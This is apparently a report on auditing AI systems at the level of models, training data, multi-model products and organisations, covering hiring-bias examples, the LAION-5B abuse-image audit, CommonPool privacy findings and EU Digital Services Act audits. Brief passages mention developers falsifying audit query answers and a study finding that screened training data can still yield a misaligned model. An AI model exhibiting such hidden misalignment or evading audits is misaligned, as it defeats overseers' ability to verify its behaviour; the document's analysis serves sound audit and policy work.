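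The study offers some support. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, which was for a language-learning tool. In October 2026, Facchini added pitches from logistics, finance, climate technology, health technology and online retail. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the average *d* across all 36 was 0.49. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

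Those exceptions are a problem for the proposal. A regulator that judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its class would assume a premium that the model barely showed for some pitches, and a developer that had removed a bias would get no credit for it. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the premium was also at least 1.6 times as large for one pitch as for another. Knowing the usual direction of an effect would therefore not be enough to decide whether a new model complied with a numerical limit.

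Other biases may not persist, as the disappearance of GPT-4.1's French premium suggests. A class of models might include one provider's models or every large language model, and an auditor would have to choose before knowing which models behave alike.

A class audit would be most useful for deciding what to test. If most earlier models favoured elite universities, an auditor should look for the same bias in the next one, but would still have to measure it.

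Facchini varied the startup's industry across the six pitches, but the model's task was always to invest in a startup. The results do not show that the same bias appears when a model ranks job applicants, approves loans or advises doctors, so they are weak evidence for a general-purpose audit that would treat those uses alike.

### The objection that harm depends on use

Critics of model audits argue that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, and that the harm depends on how they use it. Examples include the retail chain's cut-off and the DNA software that relies on an analyst's estimate. Bank supervisors accept part of this argument, since they warn in both versions of their guidance that a sound model can be risky if it is misused.

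Defenders of model audits can reply that some defects are visible before anyone uses the model. If the ranking model is supposed to be consistent but gives the same record two different scores, no employer should want it. A developer can find that fault in an afternoon and fix it once, whereas 200 employers might each take months to notice it. This is a good reason to test models early, as banks generally do before first use.

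The reply is weaker when a tendency might be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another. Facchini does not call the elite-university premium unfair, because education is not a protected characteristic and an investor might have economic reasons to value it. An employer choosing store managers would find the same premium harder to justify. An auditor of the model can measure the premium, but someone who knows how the model is being used has to judge whether the premium is acceptable.

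A failed model audit can therefore be reason enough to reject a model, but a pass cannot establish that a particular use is safe. A model that passes may still have a measurable flaw, such as the ranking model's 2.1-point penalty for women's colleges. The product averages the ranking score with an interview score, so the penalty lowers an applicant's final score by about one point. An applicant who would otherwise have scored 70.5 would miss the retail chain's cut-off of 70, but would still meet a recruiter if the cut-off were 60.

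## Auditing the model together with its training data

An auditor who finds that the ranking model takes 2.1 points off the scores of graduates of women's colleges still does not know why. Earlier employers may have rejected such graduates unfairly, or the hiring records may contain too few of them for the model to learn from. An auditor who can also read the training data can check both explanations. The software company needs to know the cause before it can fix the fault.

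The hiring product's data range from hand-labelled CVs to the text behind the language model, which the software company has probably never seen.

### What the data can reveal

Suppose only 40 of the 20,000 hiring records belong to people over 60. An auditor with query access could discover that the model ranks older applicants erratically, but would first have to think of testing for it. Counting the training records by age would give the auditor a reason to run that test.

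The records may also be out of date. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system charges higher premiums in certain parts of town. The auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then traces it to data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents.

Deleting applicants' sex from the records does not help much if other fields reveal it. To check, the auditor can train a small model to guess each applicant's sex from the remaining fields. If half the applicants are women and the guesses are right 85% of the time, the ranking model could pick up the same signals. The auditor can also see which fields the guesses relied on. Attendance at a women's college is an obvious clue, but an outsider might not think to test a two-year gap in employment.

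Access to the training data also lets an auditor check whether it contains the test questions. Suppose the language model answers 180 of 200 test questions correctly, or 90%, and the auditor finds 80 of the 200 in the training data. The model answered all 80 of those correctly but only 100 of the 120 new questions, or 83%, which is a fairer estimate of its ability.

A related problem is that a model can memorise repeated examples exactly. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites a finding that nearly 30% of the image-caption pairs in one large dataset, about 700 million, were duplicates.

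### A model that accurately predicts a biased decision

The ranking model learns to predict a label, which in the hiring records is "hired". This label reflects the managers' decisions, and they may not have chosen the people who would have done the job well.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each would have done the job well. The managers hired 400 of the capable men, only 250 of the capable women, and no one else. The model learns to predict these decisions, and for both sexes it correctly predicts 90% of the hires and 90% of the rejections.

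| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants the managers hired | 400 | 250 |
| Hired applicants the model recommends | 360 (90%) | 225 (90%) |
| Rejected applicants the model also rejects | 540 (90%) | 675 (90%) |
| Accuracy against the records | 90% | 90% |
| All applicants the model recommends | 420 | 300 |
| Capable applicants the model recommends | 370 of 500 (74%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

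(The last row assumes that the model makes mistakes about capable and unsuitable rejected applicants at the same rate.)

An auditor who compared the model's predictions with the records would find the same accuracy for men and women and might pass the model, even though a capable woman is much less likely to be recommended than a capable man. The impact ratio for women, 300 ÷ 420 or 0.71, would raise suspicion, but the auditor could not tell from it whether the managers were unfair or the women in this group really were less suited to the job. Collecting more records from the same managers would not help, because the model would only learn their preferences more precisely.

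The auditor has to investigate how the label came about. One method is to take a sample of past applications, remove the names and other signs of sex, and ask experienced recruiters to judge them again. If the recruiters would have hired many more of the rejected women than of the rejected men, the label is suspect. The new judgments may also be unfair, because the recruiters may share some of the managers' prejudices, for example about career breaks.

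### Four kinds of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which criticised the vague access rules in New York's hiring law, also compares four things an auditor might see. The last finding in the table comes from the invented hiring product.

| Kind of access | What the auditor sees | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | One group hardly appears |
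| Training procedure | The type of model, the goal it is trained towards, and the tuning and quality checks | Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" |
| Model architecture | The structure without the trained weights, including the inputs, the outputs and how the parts connect | X took half of a user's feed from accounts the user follows |
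| Trained model | The outputs for any input the auditor chooses and, with fuller access, the weights | Graduates of women's colleges score 2.1 points lower |

In the Facebook example, examining the training procedure early might have revealed the problem sooner. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and other poor content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

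Cen and Alur argue that training data alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Suppose that in past hiring records, everyone hired had retail experience and lived near the shop, while everyone rejected had no retail experience and lived far away. One model could rely on experience and another on distance, and both would match every past decision. But they would give different results for an experienced applicant who lives an hour away. An auditor with only the records could not tell which model the company was selling, but could see that experience and living nearby always occur together and ask for a test that separates them.

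That argument is right about a model's behaviour but does not apply to conclusions about the data themselves. If the criterion is that a dataset must contain no illegal images, a dataset with one illegal image fails, whichever model a developer later trains on it.

Cen and Alur's other main claim is that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model. Queries test the actual model, can cover situations that have not arisen yet, and reveal relatively little about the company's technology. The auditor can also reuse the same test when the developer changes the architecture. Query access is therefore a sensible minimum for checking claims about behaviour, as in the bias test on the ranking model, but the auditor may not need it to check claims about the data.

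Cen and Alur go too far in writing that the results of such tests are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A dishonest developer could falsify the answers, as in the simulations by Goyal and colleagues, or a provider could replace a model without changing its name. Cen and Alur list manipulation as an unsolved concern. They also accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which often matter in US law, or whether the developer followed good practice.

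### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The best-known data audit concerns LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION compiled it for research, but developers also used parts of it to train commercial image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

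The audit had to find images that the auditors should not look at. Thiel combined several methods:

- **Matching fingerprints.** Software turns each image into a short code and compares it with codes for known abuse images. A cryptographic code matches only an exact copy, while PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, can also recognise a slightly altered one.
- **Searching for neighbours.** Starting from the matches, Thiel looked for similar images elsewhere in the dataset.
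- **Classifying.** Machine-learning models picked out further candidates.
- **Outside confirmation.** The researchers did not view abuse content, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

Thiel found hundreds of known abuse images, as well as suspected new ones that outside bodies then verified. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as soon as it learned of the report. In its announcement of a cleaned version, LAION (2024) put Thiel's total at 1,008 links and complained that it had first heard of the audit from a journalist. It argued that auditors should warn an organisation before they tell the press, so that the organisation can remove dangerous material sooner. The request is reasonable, although 404 Media found public chats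 in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

To clean the dataset, LAION compared its links and images with more than 16 million codes from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, without opening any of them, and many were probably dead by then. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but that holds only for material those organisations already knew about. A new abuse image would not be on their lists, and an altered copy might not match an exact code.

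The audit did more to clean up the dataset than the models. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset could use LAION's new version to clean it, but a developer cannot remove an image from a finished model by deleting a link. When the cleaned dataset came out in August 2024, Thiel asked companies to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One older version of Stable Diffusion was still easy to obtain until Runway ML removed it that week.

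An audit before release can prevent this. Google trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, but decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the data, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### Passports and CVs in CommonPool

Later data audits have looked at privacy. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its compilers released it in 2023 for academic research, but its licence does not prohibit commercial use. Users have downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than two million times.

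The researchers downloaded a random 12.8 million items, so each item in their sample stands for about 1,000 in the full dataset. They found credit card and passport numbers in the sample, and estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of people's CVs.

The compilers tried to protect privacy with software that detects and blurs faces. In their own comparison, it found about 91% of faces, against 94% for a commercial alternative. The dataset is so large that Hong and colleagues estimated the software still missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can also turn the blurring off.

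Hong and colleagues argue that regulating a widely used dataset may work better than regulating every model built from it. One audit could help many developers. But companies often do not disclose their training data, so the researchers could not establish which commercial models, if any, had used CommonPool. Even if a dataset contains a passport number, a model trained on it may not reproduce it.

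Whether such a finding amounts to a violation depends on the law, so two auditors applying different laws could count the same CVs and reach opposite conclusions. The EU's data protection law covers personal information even if it is already public, while the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much of what they call "publicly available" information.

### Limits of data screening

A sample of 12.8 million is large enough to estimate the number of CVs, because it should contain about 136 of them. It is a poor way to look for something as rare as the abuse images in LAION-5B:

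expected number in the sample = 12,800,000 × (1,008 ÷ 5,800,000,000) ≈ 2.2

About one such sample in nine would contain none by chance. Thiel's method avoided this risk because it did not depend on a random sample. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how rare a problem is before choosing between a sample and a full search.

Auditors need software to check billions of items, and people might dispute how it classifies some of them. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on captions from two LAION datasets, including 12.8 million from the larger one. The classifier assigned a 90% probability of being hateful to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Some people would call that caption hateful and others would call it crude politics, but an auditor counting hateful captions has to decide whether to include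 it.

Filters can also remove the wrong things. Many compilers keep an image only if CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rates its caption as a good enough match. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites earlier work that gave hypothetical examples of racist or misogynist captions that would pass such a filter and reasonable ones that would fail. After its own clean-up, LAION concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own to keep abuse images out of web-scale data.

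In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model. Some harmful data may contain nothing that a screen would flag, so an auditor who approves the data should still test the model.

### Objections to opening the data

Companies regard their choice of data as a trade secret, which a secure setting could protect. The data would stay on the company's computers. The auditor would run approved calculations there, such as the share of hiring records that belong to people over 60, and take away only the totals. LAION's matching similarly found the links without anyone looking at the images. However, the auditor would still have to trust that the company had supplied the data it used for training. If the company deposited a dated fingerprint of the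 dataset with a third party before training, a later substitution would be easier to detect.

The law can also affect how willing a company is to cooperate. Cen and Alur point out that if a company is presumed compliant until the auditor proves otherwise, it gains by handing over as little as possible. If it is presumed non-compliant, it has a reason to supply enough evidence to clear itself. That second approach seems fair for a large developer but could be expensive for a small one.

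Privacy is a more awkward objection, because an audit meant to protect people can expose their personal data again. To check whether older applicants or ethnic minorities are missing from the hiring records, someone has to know applicants' ages and ethnicities. Doing the audit in a secure setting reduces the risk but does not remove it, because even a total can identify a person if the group is very small.

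Developers who scraped the web also have reason to fear copyright claims. A company that lists its sources gives potential claimants evidence that a vaguer competitor withholds. This explains why companies resist disclosure, but it is a weak reason to exempt them, because people cannot enforce their rights without knowing that a developer used their work. A disclosure law that applied equally to every developer would at least remove the advantage of being vague.

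Most deployers never see the training data. The retail chain could not audit other employers' hiring records even if the law required it, and the software company cannot inspect the text used to train the language model it rents. A duty to audit data therefore has to fall on whichever company holds them. The deployer could then receive the audit's conclusions and a description of the people and uses the data cover.

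### The EU's public summaries

The EU now requires anyone who offers a foundation model on its market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until 2027. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the template requires less detail about licensed data, and the developer must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model.

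An auditor could use a summary of the training data to decide which sources to ask about, and a newspaper could use it to find out whether a developer had scraped its articles. But the summary is not an audit, because the company writes it and the reader cannot inspect the data behind it.

Few companies complied at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any in March, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has continued the count. It published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) in August, just after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*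 listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one.

The summaries have increased in number more than they have improved in quality. AIAL grades each one for transparency and usefulness. Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it had graded by December received a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received a C. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many listed Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without stating the version, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Some wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying whether they did.

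The French developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earned top grades for usefulness with the same template, so the template is not the obstacle. These two may have had less to lose by being open, however. The grades also rest on AIAL's own reading of the law, and the group notes that some models it counts as missing a summary might share one with a related model.

California's disclosure law has had similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed broad descriptions that left out details of particular datasets. The statute asks only for a "high-level summary", so the companies could argue that they had complied.

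Better lists of sources would still leave out much of what an auditor needs. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that disclosure will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. For example, a summary could accurately describe the biased hiring records as "historical hiring decisions from retail employers" without indicating that the managers had passed over capable women.

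The Commission can ask for more than a company publishes. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. Answering a regulator confidentially avoids some of the objections about trade secrets, but the public then has to rely on the regulator to read the answer closely.

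A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates the models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine many datasets in the depth that Thiel or Hong and colleagues managed for one. In December, AIAL reported that the AI Office was still investigating whether developers had complied with the duty to publish summaries.

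## Auditing a product made of several models

An applicant to the retail chain gets one answer, either a meeting with a recruiter or a rejection. To audit the product, the auditor has to test everything that happens between the applicant's upload and that answer.

### Where the product ends

A commercial product usually contains more than models. The table adds some typical parts to the invented hiring product.

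| Part | Example in the hiring product | What an auditor could miss by leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The parser, the ranking model and the language model | Errors in the scores themselves |
| Routing | Interviews in Spanish go to a different language model | Spanish speakers get less accurate scores |
| Filters | The product rejects anyone without a work permit before scoring | The filter misreads some foreign permits |
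| Retrieval | The language model receives the job description from a database | An old description rewards the wrong skills |
| Thresholds | The cut-off of 70 | The impact ratio changes with the cut-off |
| Interface | Scores below 75 appear in red | Recruiters avoid applicants who passed narrowly |
| Human review | A recruiter can rescue a rejected applicant | Recruiters rescue men more often than women |

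The auditor can decide what to audit by starting from the audit's conclusion and including every part of the product that could change it. If the conclusion is about who meets a recruiter, the auditor needs to include the cut-off and any rescues, but not the colours that recruiters see afterwards. If it is about who gets the job, the auditor needs to include the colours as well.

The boundary of the audit also depends on whose product it is, because the software company can answer for the product as sold and the retail chain for the product as configured. When the chain lowered its cut-off from 70 to 60, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.75 to 0.92, so an audit report that omits the cut-off is almost meaningless. An auditor working for the software company could calculate the ratio at every cut-off a customer might choose. If the ratio was 0.8 or lower at cut-offs above 66, the company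 could block those settings.

Suppose the chain buys an online questionnaire from another vendor and uses it to reject some applicants before they upload a CV. The hiring product is unchanged, but fewer people reach it. If the auditor kept the old boundary, the calculation would leave out everyone the questionnaire rejected. The boundary should expand to include both tools, because the applicant still gets only one answer.

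### Passing parts, failing whole

Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply to the chain over a year.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Pass the questionnaire | 1,000 (50%) | 850 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Then reach the product's cut-off | 400 (40% of 1,000) | 289 (34% of 850) | 0.85 |
| Get through the whole process | 20% | 14.45% | 0.7225 |

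Each vendor could truthfully publish a ratio of 0.85, yet the whole process falls below four-fifths:

overall ratio = 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225

The ratios multiply like this when applicants must pass every stage and the same group does better each time. A higher pass mark for each stage would solve the problem only if the auditor knew the number of stages, and a vendor rarely knows how many other tools its customer will add. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of about 0.89 if there were two equal stages, and about 0.96 if there were five.

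Averaging the two models' scores can cause a larger gap. Suppose the ranking model and the language model each give half the men and half the women a score of 90 and everyone else 40. Each model then has an impact ratio of 1 at any cut-off. But suppose both models give 90s to the same men, while their scores for women are unrelated. Half the men then average 90 and half average 40. Among women, a quarter average 90, half average 65 and a quarter average 40. At a cut-off of 70, 50% of men and 25% of women get through, a ratio of 0.50. At a cut-off of 60, 75% of women get through but still only 50% of men, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor with separate statistics for each model could not predict either result.

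### A failing stage that a later one offsets

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the questionnaire passes 1,000 men but only 700 women, a ratio of 0.70. The hiring product then passes 400 of those men (40%) and 336 of those women (48%). Overall, 20% of men and 16.8% of women get through, a ratio of 0.84.

The process passes a test of its final result, but the 1,300 women whom the questionnaire rejected gain nothing from the higher pass rate of the other 700. An employer may still think the test is enough, since the final result determines who gets an interview. The higher pass rate may also be evidence that the questionnaire is unfair to women. If the questionnaire sets a higher bar for women, those who clear it will be stronger on average than the men who do, and a fair second stage will pass a larger share of them.

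The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test as the first step towards promotion, and Black candidates passed it at a much lower rate than white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates, but the court held that this did not excuse the test.

An auditor should therefore report the result of each stage and the overall result, and treat an offset as a pass only if the criterion applies only to the final result. An offset can also disappear when part of the system changes. If the chain replaced the hiring product with one that passed men and women at the same rate, for example, the overall ratio would drop to 0.70.

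### The general result

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that fair parts do not guarantee a fair system. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances:

difference between two people's chances ≤ distance between the two people

The distance between two people ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means they are alike in every way that matters to the decision. The definition assumes that someone can measure this distance for each task. The proofs mostly concern yes-or-no decisions that involve some chance and are made by parts that do not coordinate.

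Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose an employer and a furniture shop both bid for the space, and the shop wins whenever both bid. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 0.6. The shop bids for Ana with a probability of 0.5 and for Ben with a probability of 0.1, because Ana is much more likely to buy furniture. Both bidders are fair by their own measures. But the chances of seeing the job advertisement are:

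Ana: (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.30

Ben: (1 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.54

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with a meaningful measure of distance, some pair of fair bidders will produce an unfair result, whatever rule settles ties. This result rules out a general guarantee of fairness, but it doesn't show that most combinations are unfair. They also cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker in which real ads meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because some groups' attention was in higher demand.

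When people who are not identical get several chances, the gap between their overall chances of success can also grow. Suppose two students differ by a distance of 0.1, so the definition allows their chances to differ by 10 percentage points. Three colleges decide independently, and each admits the stronger student with a probability of 0.3 and the weaker with a probability of 0.2. Each college is fair, but the chance of getting into at least one is 66% for the stronger student and 49% for the weaker, a difference of 17 percentage points.

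Sometimes a designer can repair the system by changing only the rule that connects its parts, which an auditor who tests the parts one at a time never examines. For example, the web page could first pick an advertiser at random and then let only that one decide whether to bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.30. However, the page then shows fewer advertisements, and Ben's chance of seeing the job advertisement falls by almost half.

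The biggest practical obstacle is measuring distance, since there is no agreed way to quantify how similar two potential store managers are. Dwork and Ilvento accept that group measures are easier to use, but show that these can also mislead. Suppose the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women. It reaches more women without children, but the furniture shop still outbids it for new mothers. The figures for men and women now match, even though new mothers still don't see the advertisement. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this.

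### Systems built from several language models

Some newer products have several language models discuss a case before deciding it. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the bias of such a group can be predicted from its members. The researchers, most of whom work for the payments company Visa, put three different models in each group and asked them to judge either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a borrower was a good credit risk. The models saw one another's answers and could revise their own for up to five rounds.

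The table shows three of the groups that judged income. Bias here means the difference in accuracy between men and women. The researchers ran each group twice, once with the models reading each other's answers from the start and once with each model writing a draft first.

| Models in the group | Bias of each model alone | Bias of the group, reading from the start | Bias of the group, drafting first |
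|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Across all 20 groups, discussion usually reduced bias slightly, and the median change in this measure was a 3% fall for income and an 8% fall for credit. But in about one comparison in a hundred, the group's bias was more than double that of one of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that auditors have to evaluate the whole system. The income test used only 488 people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the rare large increases are a good reason not to rely on the average.

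In other experiments, too, combining models made results less fair in some cases and fairer in others. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests that used prompts to make individual models favour or disfavour a group of students. The bias of the whole system grew by more than the sum of the individual models' biases, in three system designs and with five language models. Because the researchers planted the bias, the result is evidence of how bias can spread, but not of how much bias real products contain. By contrast, in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models negotiate an allocation and found that the joint result could meet fairness criteria that neither model's own proposal met.

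Auditors have little theory to help them predict which will happen. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts fairness with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a system's output can reveal about one person. Researchers know how those privacy limits add up when several systems use the same data, but they have no comparable account for fairness.

### What auditors examine under the Digital Services Act

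The EU's Digital Services Act has produced the largest set of published audits of complex products. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met each of its duties under the act, from handling complaints to managing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The audit therefore covers a service such as YouTube and how the company runs it, rather than a particular model.

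The regime is also starting to cover AI products. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Its first audit report should be due around the end of 2027 under the audit rules.

Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), directly address how algorithms work together in a service. Before the audit starts, the company must explain its relevant algorithmic systems "and their interactions". The rules suggest that an auditor assessing a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees, analyse how all the algorithms behind it work together. The company must also help the auditor get information from contractors. Any samples the auditor uses must reflect changes to the service during the year and differences between personalised versions.

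The rules are weaker on testing. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, such as its procedure for checking a new feature, and analyse the evidence on compliance. But they have to test the algorithms themselves only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. They also base their criteria on benchmarks the company supplies. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that companies might then choose auditors with easy benchmarks.

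The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company cannot offset a failure on one duty with good results on another.

### What the published audits contain

That strict rule makes the overall opinion uninformative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, but 19 services received a negative overall opinion. A service that failed one duty got the same overall opinion as a service that failed many. X got a negative opinion with no negative conclusions because the Commission had so many open investigations into it. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason.

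The most common failure was a procedural one, not properly telling people what the platform had decided about content they reported. Auditors found this failure in 43% of the reports that assessed the duty. No auditor reached a negative conclusion on recommender systems, although in the previous round 13% to 25% of conclusions had been negative, depending on the duty. The platforms may have improved, but KPMG, which audits some of them, notes that many still explain poorly how their systems weigh different factors.

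Critics doubt that the auditors looked closely enough to find such problems. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY, which audited YouTube, declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. Holznagel also describes a fault in how a product's parts fit together. Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version did not stay on after a user chose it, but EY did not raise this. An auditor who checks only that the option exists and works would not notice if the profiled feed returned when the user reopened the app.

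Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked the same duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. For the duty to let users change their recommendations, YouTube's auditor compared results before and after changing the options. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram reported that the options were available and easy to reach. TikTok's auditor wrote that it could not determine whether the options had worked all year, because it lacked evidence about every change to the system.

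TikTok received the worse conclusion because of that admission. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion after claiming to have validated how the platform separates minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figure. Companies therefore have little reason to want a frank auditor. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. The researchers recommend adding sock-puppet tests with simulated users, which some of them have run in their own research.

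Other comparisons found similar inconsistency. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) reviewed 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute likened comparing the recommender audits to "comparing apples to artichokes". DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors had passed all eight platforms on the duty to let users label paid promotions, but had interpreted that duty differently.

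The choice of auditor also matters. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three large accountancy firms conducted 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI Consulting, a smaller consultancy, audited X and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the management of systemic risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

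Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI has since found another client, Pornhub, non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year and rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. Auditors can thus use these rules to reach firm conclusions about a whole product, but the act does not stop a company from replacing an auditor that does so.

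### The costs of a larger unit

The vendors of the questionnaire and the hiring product could each blame the other for the overall ratio of 0.7225. To raise it to 0.8, one vendor could improve its own ratio from 0.85 to about 0.94, or both could reach about 0.89. Testing cannot determine which vendor should make the improvement. When the gap comes from averaging two models with perfect ratios, removing either model would close it, so neither model causes it alone. It makes the most sense to give the duty to the retail chain, because it chose the combination, but it would need a legal or contractual right to information from both vendors.

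Auditing from outside has the same weakness. Auditors can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them, which captures the product as people use it. But Harpenau and colleagues note that causes are hard to establish with this method, because the volunteers differ in many ways the auditor cannot observe.

Vendors may refuse to open their components, and a long supply chain makes this worse. Terzis and colleagues describe platforms that buy content moderation from several suppliers and auditors that subcontract the technical work, which makes everyone's independence harder to check. But a vendor's secrecy hinders a product audit less than a model audit, because the auditor can measure how many men and women get through without having to see inside the questionnaire. The auditor needs the vendor mainly to explain a bad result.

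A product audit can also go out of date sooner than a model audit, because more parts can change. If the chain kept a dated record of every model version, filter and cut-off, it would know when to repeat the audit. A similar record would have given TikTok's auditor much of the evidence it lacked.

Repeating the audit can be expensive. If the hiring product has three models with two versions each, two screen layouts and five permitted cut-offs, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 combinations. An auditor with a limited budget could test the combinations that customers use most, or choose a set that includes every pair of settings at least once, which takes only ten tests here. Those ten would reveal a fault that arises whenever a certain version of the ranking model is used with a certain cut-off, but could miss one that also requires a particular version of the parser.

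## Auditing the organisation and the setting of use

An auditor could test every combination of models, filters and cut-offs in the hiring product and still not know who at the software company decides to release a new version, or what recruiters do with the scores. People who think auditing models, datasets and products is too narrow usually propose auditing one of two larger units. One is the company that builds the systems, including its internal tools, security and how it makes decisions. The other is the setting of use, which includes the staff who act on a system's results, the people it affects and the rules of the institution around it. For the hiring product, the first audit would take place at the software company and the second at the retail chain.

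### How a sound product can mislead an auditor about its maker

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes the most detailed case for auditing the company. It covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best available. It argues that auditors should treat the whole company as the main level of analysis, even if an audit covers only one part. Otherwise they risk "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about a part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

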